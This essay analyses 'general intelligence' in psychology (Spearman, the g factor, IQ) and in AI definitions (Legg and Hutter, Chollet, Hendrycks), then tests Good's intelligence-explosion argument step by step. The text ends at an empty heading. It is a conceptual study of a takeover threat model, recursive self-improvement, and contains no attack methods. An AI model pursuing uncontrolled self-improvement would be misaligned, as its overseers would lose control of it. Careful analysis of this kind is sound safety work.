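# General intelligence in AI safety arguments and in psychology

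## What "general intelligence" refers to in psychology and in AI

"General intelligence" is a technical phrase with different meanings in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists who study mental tests use it when they ask why some people do better than others on nearly every kind of test. AI researchers use it when they ask what lets a single system handle many kinds of problem, such as a proof, a contract or a broken pump. According to an influential argument about the dangers of AI, a machine with enough general intelligence could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and AI might far surpass human abilities within months. Whether a century of research on human test scores bears on this argument depends on which meaning of "general intelligence" each step requires.

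### Differences between people, and abilities people share

In a 2022 comment on the forum thread *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller distinguished two meanings of "intelligence". He wrote that cognitive and evolutionary psychologists can use the word for the mental abilities that humans everywhere share, while IQ researchers use it for differences between individuals. In psychology, "general intelligence" is the IQ researchers' term, and Miller complained that AI writers mistake it for the name of a special mental faculty.

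This point follows from how the statistics work, so it doesn't depend on the forum comment being a strong source. Nearly every child learns to speak, which is an extraordinary ability by the standards of other animals. Yet a test of whether adults can follow a simple spoken sentence would give almost everyone the same score, so the ability would barely show up in research on why people differ. Conversely, a thousand exact copies of one AI program might each be able to translate, prove theorems and plan a journey, but a psychologist who compared them would find no general intelligence in the IQ researcher's sense, because no copy would do better than any other.

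AI researchers mean something closer to the shared abilities. Another commenter quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition, under which a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Miller agreed that this definition matched the shared-abilities sense much better than the IQ sense. The match is imperfect because AI researchers ask about a single system, which need not belong to a species.

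### Correlations, factors, IQ scores and benchmarks

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Take five pupils who finish first to fifth in French, and suppose that in mathematics the same pupils finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth. The two orders nearly agree. To put a number on the agreement, write down how far each pupil moved (1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 places), square those differences and add them up, which gives 4. The rank correlation is then

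1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8,

or in general 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is a pupil's difference in rank and n the number of pupils. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders come out near 0. Nothing in the calculation depends on how good the pupils are. If a brilliant teacher doubled every pupil's knowledge of both subjects, the order would stay the same and so would the correlation.

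A factor is a calculated variable that summarizes a table of correlations. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, published a famous example of such a table in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). It compares preparatory school boys' places in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to hear small differences in pitch, and their musical talent. Every correlation is positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch and music. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. An analyst supposes that each boy has one unobserved score, and works out how strongly each subject would have to correlate with that score to reproduce the table. That correlation is the subject's loading. If a single factor is enough, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's table, classics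 has a loading of about 0.96 and French about 0.88, and their product is 0.84, close to the observed 0.83. When analysts extract a factor in this way from people's scores on varied mental tests, they call it the g factor.

An IQ score is based on a person's rank in a population. Testers add up the person's results on a set of subtests, compare the total with those of a large sample of other people, and convert the rank to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means that the person did better than about 98 percent of the comparison group, not that they have 30 percent more of some ability than a person who scored 100. The name "intelligence quotient" dates from when testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age.

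This is why Miller criticized the idea of a superintelligent machine as a person with an IQ of 900, "whatever that would mean". A score of 900 is 53 standard deviations above the average. IQ scales assume a normal distribution, in which fewer than one person in 10^600 would score that high, so no population could contain anyone with that score. A machine might still be far more capable than any human, but IQ is the wrong unit for describing it.

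AI researchers measure their systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming problems that each come with an automatic check. A model (a trained AI system) that solves 350 of them scores 70 percent. Unlike an IQ score, this figure does not depend on how others performed, but it does depend on which problems the designers chose. The same model might score 30 percent on 500 harder problems. Researchers can also treat AI models the way Spearman treated schoolboys, by putting the scores of many models on many benchmarks into one table. From the correlations, they can extract a factor that describes how the models differ from one another.

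### Where the terms come from

Spearman wanted to learn whether people with sharper senses are also more intelligent. He tested how finely twenty-four children at a village school could tell apart tones, shades of light and weights, and collected ratings of their cleverness in class and their common sense outside it. The average correlation between the sense tests and the ratings was 0.38. He reasoned that imperfect measurement had lowered this figure. The ratings correlated with one another at only 0.55 and the sense tests at only 0.25, so he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives slightly more than 1. After checking by another method, he settled on a true correlation of almost exactly 1. Spearman concluded that the sense tests and the ratings all had the same thing in common, which he provisionally named "General Intelligence".

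Spearman's correction accounts for the entire increase from 0.38 to 1. He treated whatever made the three sense tests disagree as error in measuring one underlying thing, which comes close to assuming that there is one underlying thing. He was more careful about what that thing might be. His general law allows for a group of functions instead of a single one, and he left the question of its nature out of the paper. The phrase "general intelligence" served to rank people from the start. Spearman hoped that examiners would measure candidates' general intelligence and weigh it against the other qualities a post demands, such as honesty or force of will.

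The idea of a machine that surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks has a separate history, which began without the phrase "general intelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he predicted an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares the machine with the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't depend on correlations between test scores in a population.

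Writers on AI now use several terms for parts of what Good described. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability produced by this process. A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, while a slower takeoff would take years or decades. Each of the first two can happen without the next, though people often conflate them. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, every generation takes a year, and each improvement is half the size of the one before. Recursive self-improvement would then continue forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Growth could also be explosive by any ordinary economic standard and still take five years to get from human-level to far superhuman AI,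 which would be an intelligence explosion without a fast takeoff.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant machines that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military role. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He was concerned with replacing people because a war machine that needs no people can go into action without delay or resistance. He also raises the possibility that such systems would help improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion, so the two ideas have appeared together since the earliest known use of the term AGI.

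Gubrud's coinage did not spread. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the term, described its origin in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and "strong AI" already referred in philosophy to a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In a 2020 interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was less sure and said the suggestion came from either Legg or another researcher, Peter Voss. Sources also differ slightly on dates. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial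 general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularized the term in 2007.

According to the interview, part of the reasoning behind the name was that psychology already had a general intelligence, the g factor, so a machine version would be artificial general intelligence. Goertzel's 2011 account lists the connection with g among the term's strengths. The people who named AGI therefore borrowed from psychology on purpose, but they did not adopt its method of giving a battery of tests to a population. No one in 2002 had a population of AI systems to test, and the book was about what a single machine might be able to do. Goertzel also had doubts about the word "general" because, in his view, every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

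Companies have since adopted the term for a goal they say they are pursuing, but it still has no settled meaning. In March, Fortune (2026) called it "stubbornly amorphous", when AI companies together worth more than $1 trillion said they were racing toward it. Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers had just published a paper on how to measure it.

### Four labels

With one phrase covering so much, it helps to have a separate name for each thing that people use it for.

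| Label | What it describes | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| g factor | The statistical factor that summarizes the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests | Many people taking the same set of tests |
| Cross-domain ability | The capacity of a single system to learn and act well in many different domains; this is what writers on AI usually mean by general intelligence | One system at work on varied tasks |
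| General capability factor | The main factor in the benchmark scores of many AI models | Many models run on the same benchmarks |
| Research ability | How well a system does the work of improving AI systems | A system's results on AI research tasks, or its effect on the pace of research |

An argument about AI can use "intelligence" in several senses without establishing how they are connected. One argument is that tests show human intelligence is general and AI models are becoming more intelligent every year, so they will become good at AI research along with everything else, and will then improve themselves. The first premise is about the g factor, the second rests on benchmark scores if it rests on data, and the conclusion is about research ability. Each premise can be true in its own sense without supporting the conclusion. Similarly, the five pupils' marks in French and mathematics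 correlate at 0.8, but this doesn't show that a month of extra French lessons would raise a pupil's mark in mathematics, which one could learn only by giving the lessons and checking the marks.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction by arguing that, because g is only a statistical summary, general intelligence does not exist and AGI is therefore a confused idea. A summary of how humans differ cannot settle what one machine can do. If psychologists abandoned the g factor, a system with broad cross-domain ability would be just as possible, and as dangerous or useful, as before.

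Cross-domain ability and research ability are the hardest pair to distinguish, since AI research draws on programming, mathematics, writing and judgment. Still, a system might be passable at a thousand tasks without adding anything to AI research, or might greatly speed up that research despite being very bad at running a mine. Good defined his machine by all intellectual activities, but the explosion he predicted depends on only one of them, the design of machines. Using "general intelligence" loosely can therefore make the case for self-improvement look weaker than it is, because it suggests that self-improvement cannot start until a machine is good at everything.

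## How AI researchers define general intelligence

Cross-domain ability is still a loose idea. Anyone comparing two systems has to decide which domains count, and whether a system must already be good at them or only able to learn them. AI researchers have made these decisions differently, so one system can be more intelligent than another by one definition and less intelligent by a different one. A claim that a system has general intelligence therefore can't be checked unless it comes with a definition. On September 6, 2026, for example, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, responded to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra by posting "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

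### A capacity to learn

Writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) usually define general intelligence as a capacity to learn. A system has more of it if it can learn to understand and act in a wider variety of domains, including ones its designers never considered. A chess program that beats every human but can't learn to do anything else has almost no general intelligence in this sense. Bees build hives and beavers build dams because evolution equipped each species for that one job. Humans can learn to do either, and they also learned calculus, which evolution cannot have specifically prepared them for.

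The definition sets no level of performance, so a system could be general without being human-level. People tend to treat the two terms as synonyms because humans are the only species known to have such breadth. But humans also evolved special talents for throwing, running and guessing what other people are up to. A machine could lack all of these, perform worse than a person at nearly everything, and still be able to learn an enormous range of subjects. Generality also doesn't require solving every problem. Cryptographers use functions that scramble a message so thoroughly that, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can recover it. Humans and bees both fail at that task, but humans are still far more general.

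Alignment writers use a comparison with flight to distinguish this capacity from the g factor. Suppose an engineer trying to build the first airplane measured hundreds of pigeons on speed, turning and endurance, and found that the fast ones also turned well. The engineer could calculate a "Fly-Q" for each pigeon that summarized how pigeons differ, but it wouldn't explain how wings keep a bird in the air, because every pigeon in the sample has wings. For the same reason, alignment writers care more about what separates humans from chimpanzees than about what separates one human from another. The comparison is a reason not to confuse these two questions, but it doesn't prove that g is irrelevant, since an engineer who found that wing area explained most of Fly-Q would have learned something about flight.

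Many alignment writers hypothesize that this breadth comes from subproblems shared by tasks that look very different, such as breaking a long plan into steps. A system that gets better at these subproblems would then get better at many tasks together. Nobody disputes that driving a red car and driving a blue one share subproblems, or that a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe without being able to do anything else. People disagree about the cases in between, such as whether an AI that is a superb engineer would need only a little more to become a superb manipulator of people. The definition doesn't settle whether breadth comes from shared subproblems, because a system could in principle get it from thousands of unrelated skills.

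In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, gave a more compact definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He used optimization to mean steering the world toward outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, and he proposed measuring it by how rare such outcomes are. If only 1 in 1,024 possible warehouse layouts is at least as good as the one a system found, the system has done 10 bits of optimization, because 2^10 = 1,024. Efficiency is the amount of optimization divided by the resources used. Natural selection is a powerful optimizer because it produced eyes and wings, but a very inefficient one because it took many millions of years to do so.

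Yudkowsky's definition makes speed and resource use part of intelligence, but ranking systems by it requires further choices. One is how to add bits of optimization in warehouse layout to bits of optimization in chess. Another is which resources to count. If one system needs a tenth of the time but ten times the electricity of another, their ranking depends on that choice.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

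Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to settle all such choices in one formula. They collected definitions from psychologists, starting with Alfred Binet, the pioneer of intelligence testing, and condensed them into the informal definition that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

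In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any task fits this pattern with suitable rewards.

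The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ. This value lies between 0 and 1 because Legg and Hutter exclude environments where the total reward could exceed 1. E is the set of all remaining environments whose behavior, including any randomness, a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment's contribution to the total is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

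The environments must be weighted unequally, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. For example, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58, but a sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, which is also the answer that people who write IQ tests mark as correct.

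A toy case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 1 bit and a complex one with a complexity of 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A is good in the simple environment and nearly useless in the complex one, while agent B does fairly well in both.

| Agent | Reward in simple environment | Reward in complex environment | Plain average | Υ |
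|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4125 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.6/2 + 0.8/8 = 0.4000 |

B has a much higher plain average, but A has the higher universal intelligence. The simple environment counts four times as much as the complex one, so B's deficit of 0.2 in the simple environment slightly outweighs its advantage of 0.7 in the complex one.

The ranking also depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because the length of the shortest program for an environment varies between machines. A machine with a built-in instruction for chess needs only a few bits to specify chess. If a different reference machine reversed the two complexities in the toy case, A would score 0.15 and B 0.475.

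Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of reference machine hardly mattered. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by no more than that length. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a translation program of only 20 bits could change the weight by a factor of about a million. Hutter later came to a much harsher view. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also described reference machines that make AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, behave very badly.

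Other critics object to favoring simple environments at all. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), even though almost all environments are more complex than that. These simpler environments aren't all trivial puzzles, because short programs can produce intricate behavior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

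Nobody can compute Υ for a real system, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter called this the main drawback of their definition and hoped for approximations.

Even so, the formula makes clear that Υ is a property of a single agent, which the phrase "general intelligence" tends to hide. Testing other agents would not change that agent's Υ. Legg and Hutter discuss the g factor in their survey of psychology, but their formula contains no correlations, population, or reference to humans.

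### From the formula to "human level"

Nearly two decades later, both men helped write a Google DeepMind study of what might come after AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the universal intelligence score to justify treating machine intelligence as a continuum that runs from human-level AGI through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI, the unreachable upper limit. They add that their use of the score is "not literal" and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

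When AI researchers need thresholds, they compare AI with people. An AGI performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks, even if the experts spend ten years on a single problem and the ASI takes perhaps a tenth of that time. The experts have only 2010 technology, because otherwise they could always match an ASI by first building one.

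The formula gives Genewein and colleagues' continuum some mathematical respectability, but it doesn't place any system on it. Their comparison of AGI with ASI doesn't need the formula, because a system that beats large teams of experts at virtually everything is ahead under almost any sensible weighting. The formula would matter much more for comparing two systems with different strengths, but nobody can compute it for them. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have jagged profiles, well above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

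"Human level" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the median human or to the median person skilled at a task. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "competent" level in an earlier DeepMind classification. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that this classification compares AI with skilled people. A competent AGI matches the 50th percentile of them, and an expert AGI the 90th. The median skilled person is only slightly better than the median adult at everyday tasks, but far better at drafting a contract or designing a computer chip, which the median adult can't do at all. The median adult can't do AI research either, so a system could match the median adult at it and contribute nothing.

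### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued against measuring intelligence by skill, even across many tasks, because developers can give a system skill through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how much the new situations differ from those it has practiced on.

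If two programs play a new card game equally well, but one needed 20 practice hands and the other 20 million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. He would rate it lower if its designers had built in the strategy for a nearly identical game, or if the test hands closely resembled the practice hands. Universal intelligence does not adjust for these advantages, because an agent with a ready-made strategy can collect the same reward as one that has to work the strategy out.

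Chollet also held that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. For general AI he chose a human range, arguing that researchers should compare machines with humans and that the machines should start with similar basic knowledge. This avoids the problem with reference machines, but it makes humans the standard.

He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure intelligence in this sense. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for humans and hard to solve from memory. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same type. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This version puts an AI agent into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal.

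AI systems have largely caught up with all three. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass 90 percent on the original puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026. These entries had to run offline on puzzles that the entrants had not seen.

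Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the same system scored 99.9 percent with a different connection to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the model's history when it grew long. NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 percent to 100 percent by building a fuller agent system around it.

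Memory seems to explain much of this, which makes sense for games whose rules a player has to discover. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system scored about 76 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor, without training on the test games.

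These are real successes at learning from little information, since the system must infer the rule of each game or puzzle on the spot. They are weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defined it, because a score partly reflects the design of the harness and isn't adjusted for what the model had already learned in training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the risk that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle measures only aptitude for that class. Only other tests could show whether the same systems would learn an unfamiliar trade or science as efficiently.

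### A checklist of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the opposite approach to Chollet by measuring many abilities directly. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities to include, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by factor-analyzing decades of test results.

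The map has three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains how the definition of AGI corresponds to the middle layer. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten areas from that layer, left out physical ones such as touch and movement, and made each area worth 10 points out of 100.

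| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
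| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

More than half of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives the same two totals, so the published scores are for models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer systems' success on ARC puzzles can't substitute for totals for these systems. Chollet thinks the puzzles test what is central to intelligence, but this scheme counts them under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth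 10 points altogether.

The profile of scores deserves more attention than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues say the total could mislead, because a system with 90 points but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but their score lets strong areas make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection to averaging the areas. An alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero would make the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

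A machine's total on this checklist is not a g score, even though the checklist comes from research on human intelligence. The g factor summarizes correlations across many people's results, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues graded one system at a time and chose to give each area equal weight, without using correlations.

The human correlations don't automatically carry over to machines, either. A person with outstanding mathematics scores will probably also do better than average at memorizing a story, but GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. This one profile doesn't show whether scores vary together across AI models. The checklist takes from psychology a well-tested inventory of human mental abilities, which is useful for spotting gaps that ordinary benchmarks miss.

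Hendrycks and colleagues also define "recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They list it separately from AGI and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

### Objections to a single scale

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that brains are extremely general, and that a system that general could in principle learn anything computable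 given enough time, memory and data.

A simple count supports LeCun's premise. A list of 60 yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2^60 ways, about a billion billion, and a rule that judges these lists of answers must assign a yes or no to each one. Most such rules have no pattern, so learning one means storing the whole table, which would take more than 100,000 terabytes. Humans could never learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules, though hardly anyone would want to. Alignment writers claimed only that humans can learn far more than other animals, not that they can learn everything, and LeCun's argument doesn't challenge that claim. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't settle much either, because a system that needs a million years to learn a trade is of no practical use.

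The two men disagree less about what machines might do than the exchange suggests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, calls AGI a flawed concept and proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a different goal. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and could also do tasks that humans can't. This is a demanding form of cross-domain ability, so anyone who worries about a machine with broad learning ability has just as much reason to worry about this one.

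The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more precise objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept a definition much like Legg and Hutter's, on which general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that this ability can be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices. Doing so would require sorting all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. For every model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different figure. Human-centered weights don't solve the problem. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a list that left out such tasks would favor what humans happen to be good at.

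They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and oddly poor at others, sometimes within the same domain. So a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that humans lack it. A high IQ score doesn't show that a system has it, either. Skill at IQ puzzles may correlate with broader abilities in humans, but that doesn't mean it does in AI.

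Leike and Hutter's result supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main point, because universal intelligence was the most serious attempt to find weights that aren't arbitrary, and its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker where they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different human skills correlate poorly, which fits badly with tables like Spearman's. But they don't need that claim, because even if all human abilities correlated strongly, the weights for comparing a person with a machine would still be a matter of choice.

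Their argument does not apply to a machine that is better than humans at every task, such as the ultraintelligent machine Good defined. In the toy case, the ranking of A and B changed with the weights because each was better in one environment. An agent C that earned 0.9 in both environments would beat A and B under every set of positive weights, so one could call it more intelligent without choosing the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a machine with a mixture of strengths and gaps is much more likely. For such a machine, "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks and weights them. Claims about how fast intelligence is growing have the same problem because, as they point out, an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

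The definitions differ in what they measure, in the tasks they cover, and in whether they need humans as a standard.

| Definition | What it measures | Over which tasks | Relative to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sense in alignment writing | Breadth of what a system can learn | Open-ended, including domains its designers did not foresee | Other species; no fixed level |
| Yudkowsky's | Optimization achieved per unit of resources | Many domains, with no fixed list | No one |
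| Legg and Hutter's | Expected reward | All computable environments with capped rewards, with more weight on simple ones | No one, but the result depends on a reference machine |
| Genewein and colleagues' AGI | Performance | Most cognitive tasks | The median human |
| Chollet's | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | A stated range; for general AI, a human one | Humans with similar starting knowledge |
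| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Proficiency in ten areas | Tests adapted from those for humans | A well-educated adult |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' | Ability to learn to exceed humans | Anything important that humans do, plus gaps in human skill | Humans |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel's | Ability to achieve goals by using information | Whichever goals and environments are of interest | No one, and with no single total |

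## The argument from general intelligence to rapid self-improvement

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on comparisons such as "more intelligent than any human" and "more intelligent than its designer", and the tasks that matter for these comparisons change from one step of the argument to the next. The steps are:

1. Someone builds an AI that exceeds humans in intelligence.
2. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task, so this AI does it better than humans do.
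3. The AI therefore designs a successor more intelligent than itself, which designs a better one again.
4. The gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.
5. The AI at the end of the line far exceeds humans in nearly every domain.

Good took step 4 for granted, writing that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once machines could design better machines.

Steps 2 to 4 form a loop that requires only research ability. An AI that knew no chemistry and couldn't understand jokes could still continue the loop, as long as each system built a better AI researcher than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that the loop could even start with a system far less intelligent overall than a person, if that system could design a significantly better one, which could do the same in turn. He thought it an open question whether any such system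 is possible.

Step 5 is about cross-domain ability, and it needs a further premise, that gains in research ability bring gains in other domains. Without that premise, an AI could repeat the loop many times and become a superb designer of AI without getting better at medicine or diplomacy. No step requires the g factor or the general capability factor. Both summarize how the members of a group differ, whereas the argument is about successive machines. At most, they could be evidence that abilities tend to improve together.

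The steps also don't specify how long a generation takes, so a fast takeoff needs a separate argument. Chalmers discusses one called the speed explosion. Suppose AIs that design computers need two years to double computing speed. Running on the faster computers, they do the same amount of work in one year and double the speed again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the doubling, but perhaps only after a very large gain in speed.

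### Substituting one meaning at a time

The argument equivocates if its steps hold only when "intelligence" changes meaning between them. One can test for this by replacing the word throughout with a label that has a single fixed meaning and checking which step, if any, fails.

If intelligence means the g factor, step 1 is unclear. A person's g describes where they stand relative to other people, so "exceeds humans in g" has no settled meaning for an AI. If the phrase means only that the AI scores higher on the same tests, step 2 doesn't follow.

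The argument works much better if "intelligence" means research ability. Step 1 becomes a claim that researchers can test, and step 2 becomes true by definition. Step 3 follows from reasoning in Good's argument that Chalmers spells out. Humans built the first such AI, so it can't be better than the best AI humans can design. An AI that is better than humans at designing AI can build something better than that, and therefore better than itself. Step 4 remains open. The argument then fails at step 5, because it has established only that the last machine in the series is extremely good at AI research.

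If intelligence means cross-domain ability, step 5 is about the right kind of intelligence, but step 2 fails because an AI might be able to learn more trades than any person and still be a mediocre AI researcher.

Good avoided this problem by requiring his machine to beat the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, so step 2 follows logically from step 1. But this makes step 1 very demanding, and a machine that meets it has reached most of step 5 before the loop begins. The argument then concerns how much further such a machine could go, and gives no reason to think that a narrower research system would ever become one.

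| Step | g factor | Research ability | Cross-domain ability | Good's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI exceeds humans | Fails: no settled meaning for a machine | Testable | Testable, given a list of domains | Testable, but very demanding |
| 2. It designs AI better | Does not follow | True by definition | Fails: breadth doesn't guarantee it | True by definition |
| 3. Its successor is better again | Does not follow | Follows, unless designs have reached a limit | Follows only if step 2 is granted | Follows, unless designs have reached a limit |
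| 4. Gains hold up | No scale to measure them on | Open | Open | Open |
| 5. Far above humans nearly everywhere | Does not follow | Fails without a link to other abilities | Follows if steps 2 to 4 hold | Largely granted at step 1 |

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

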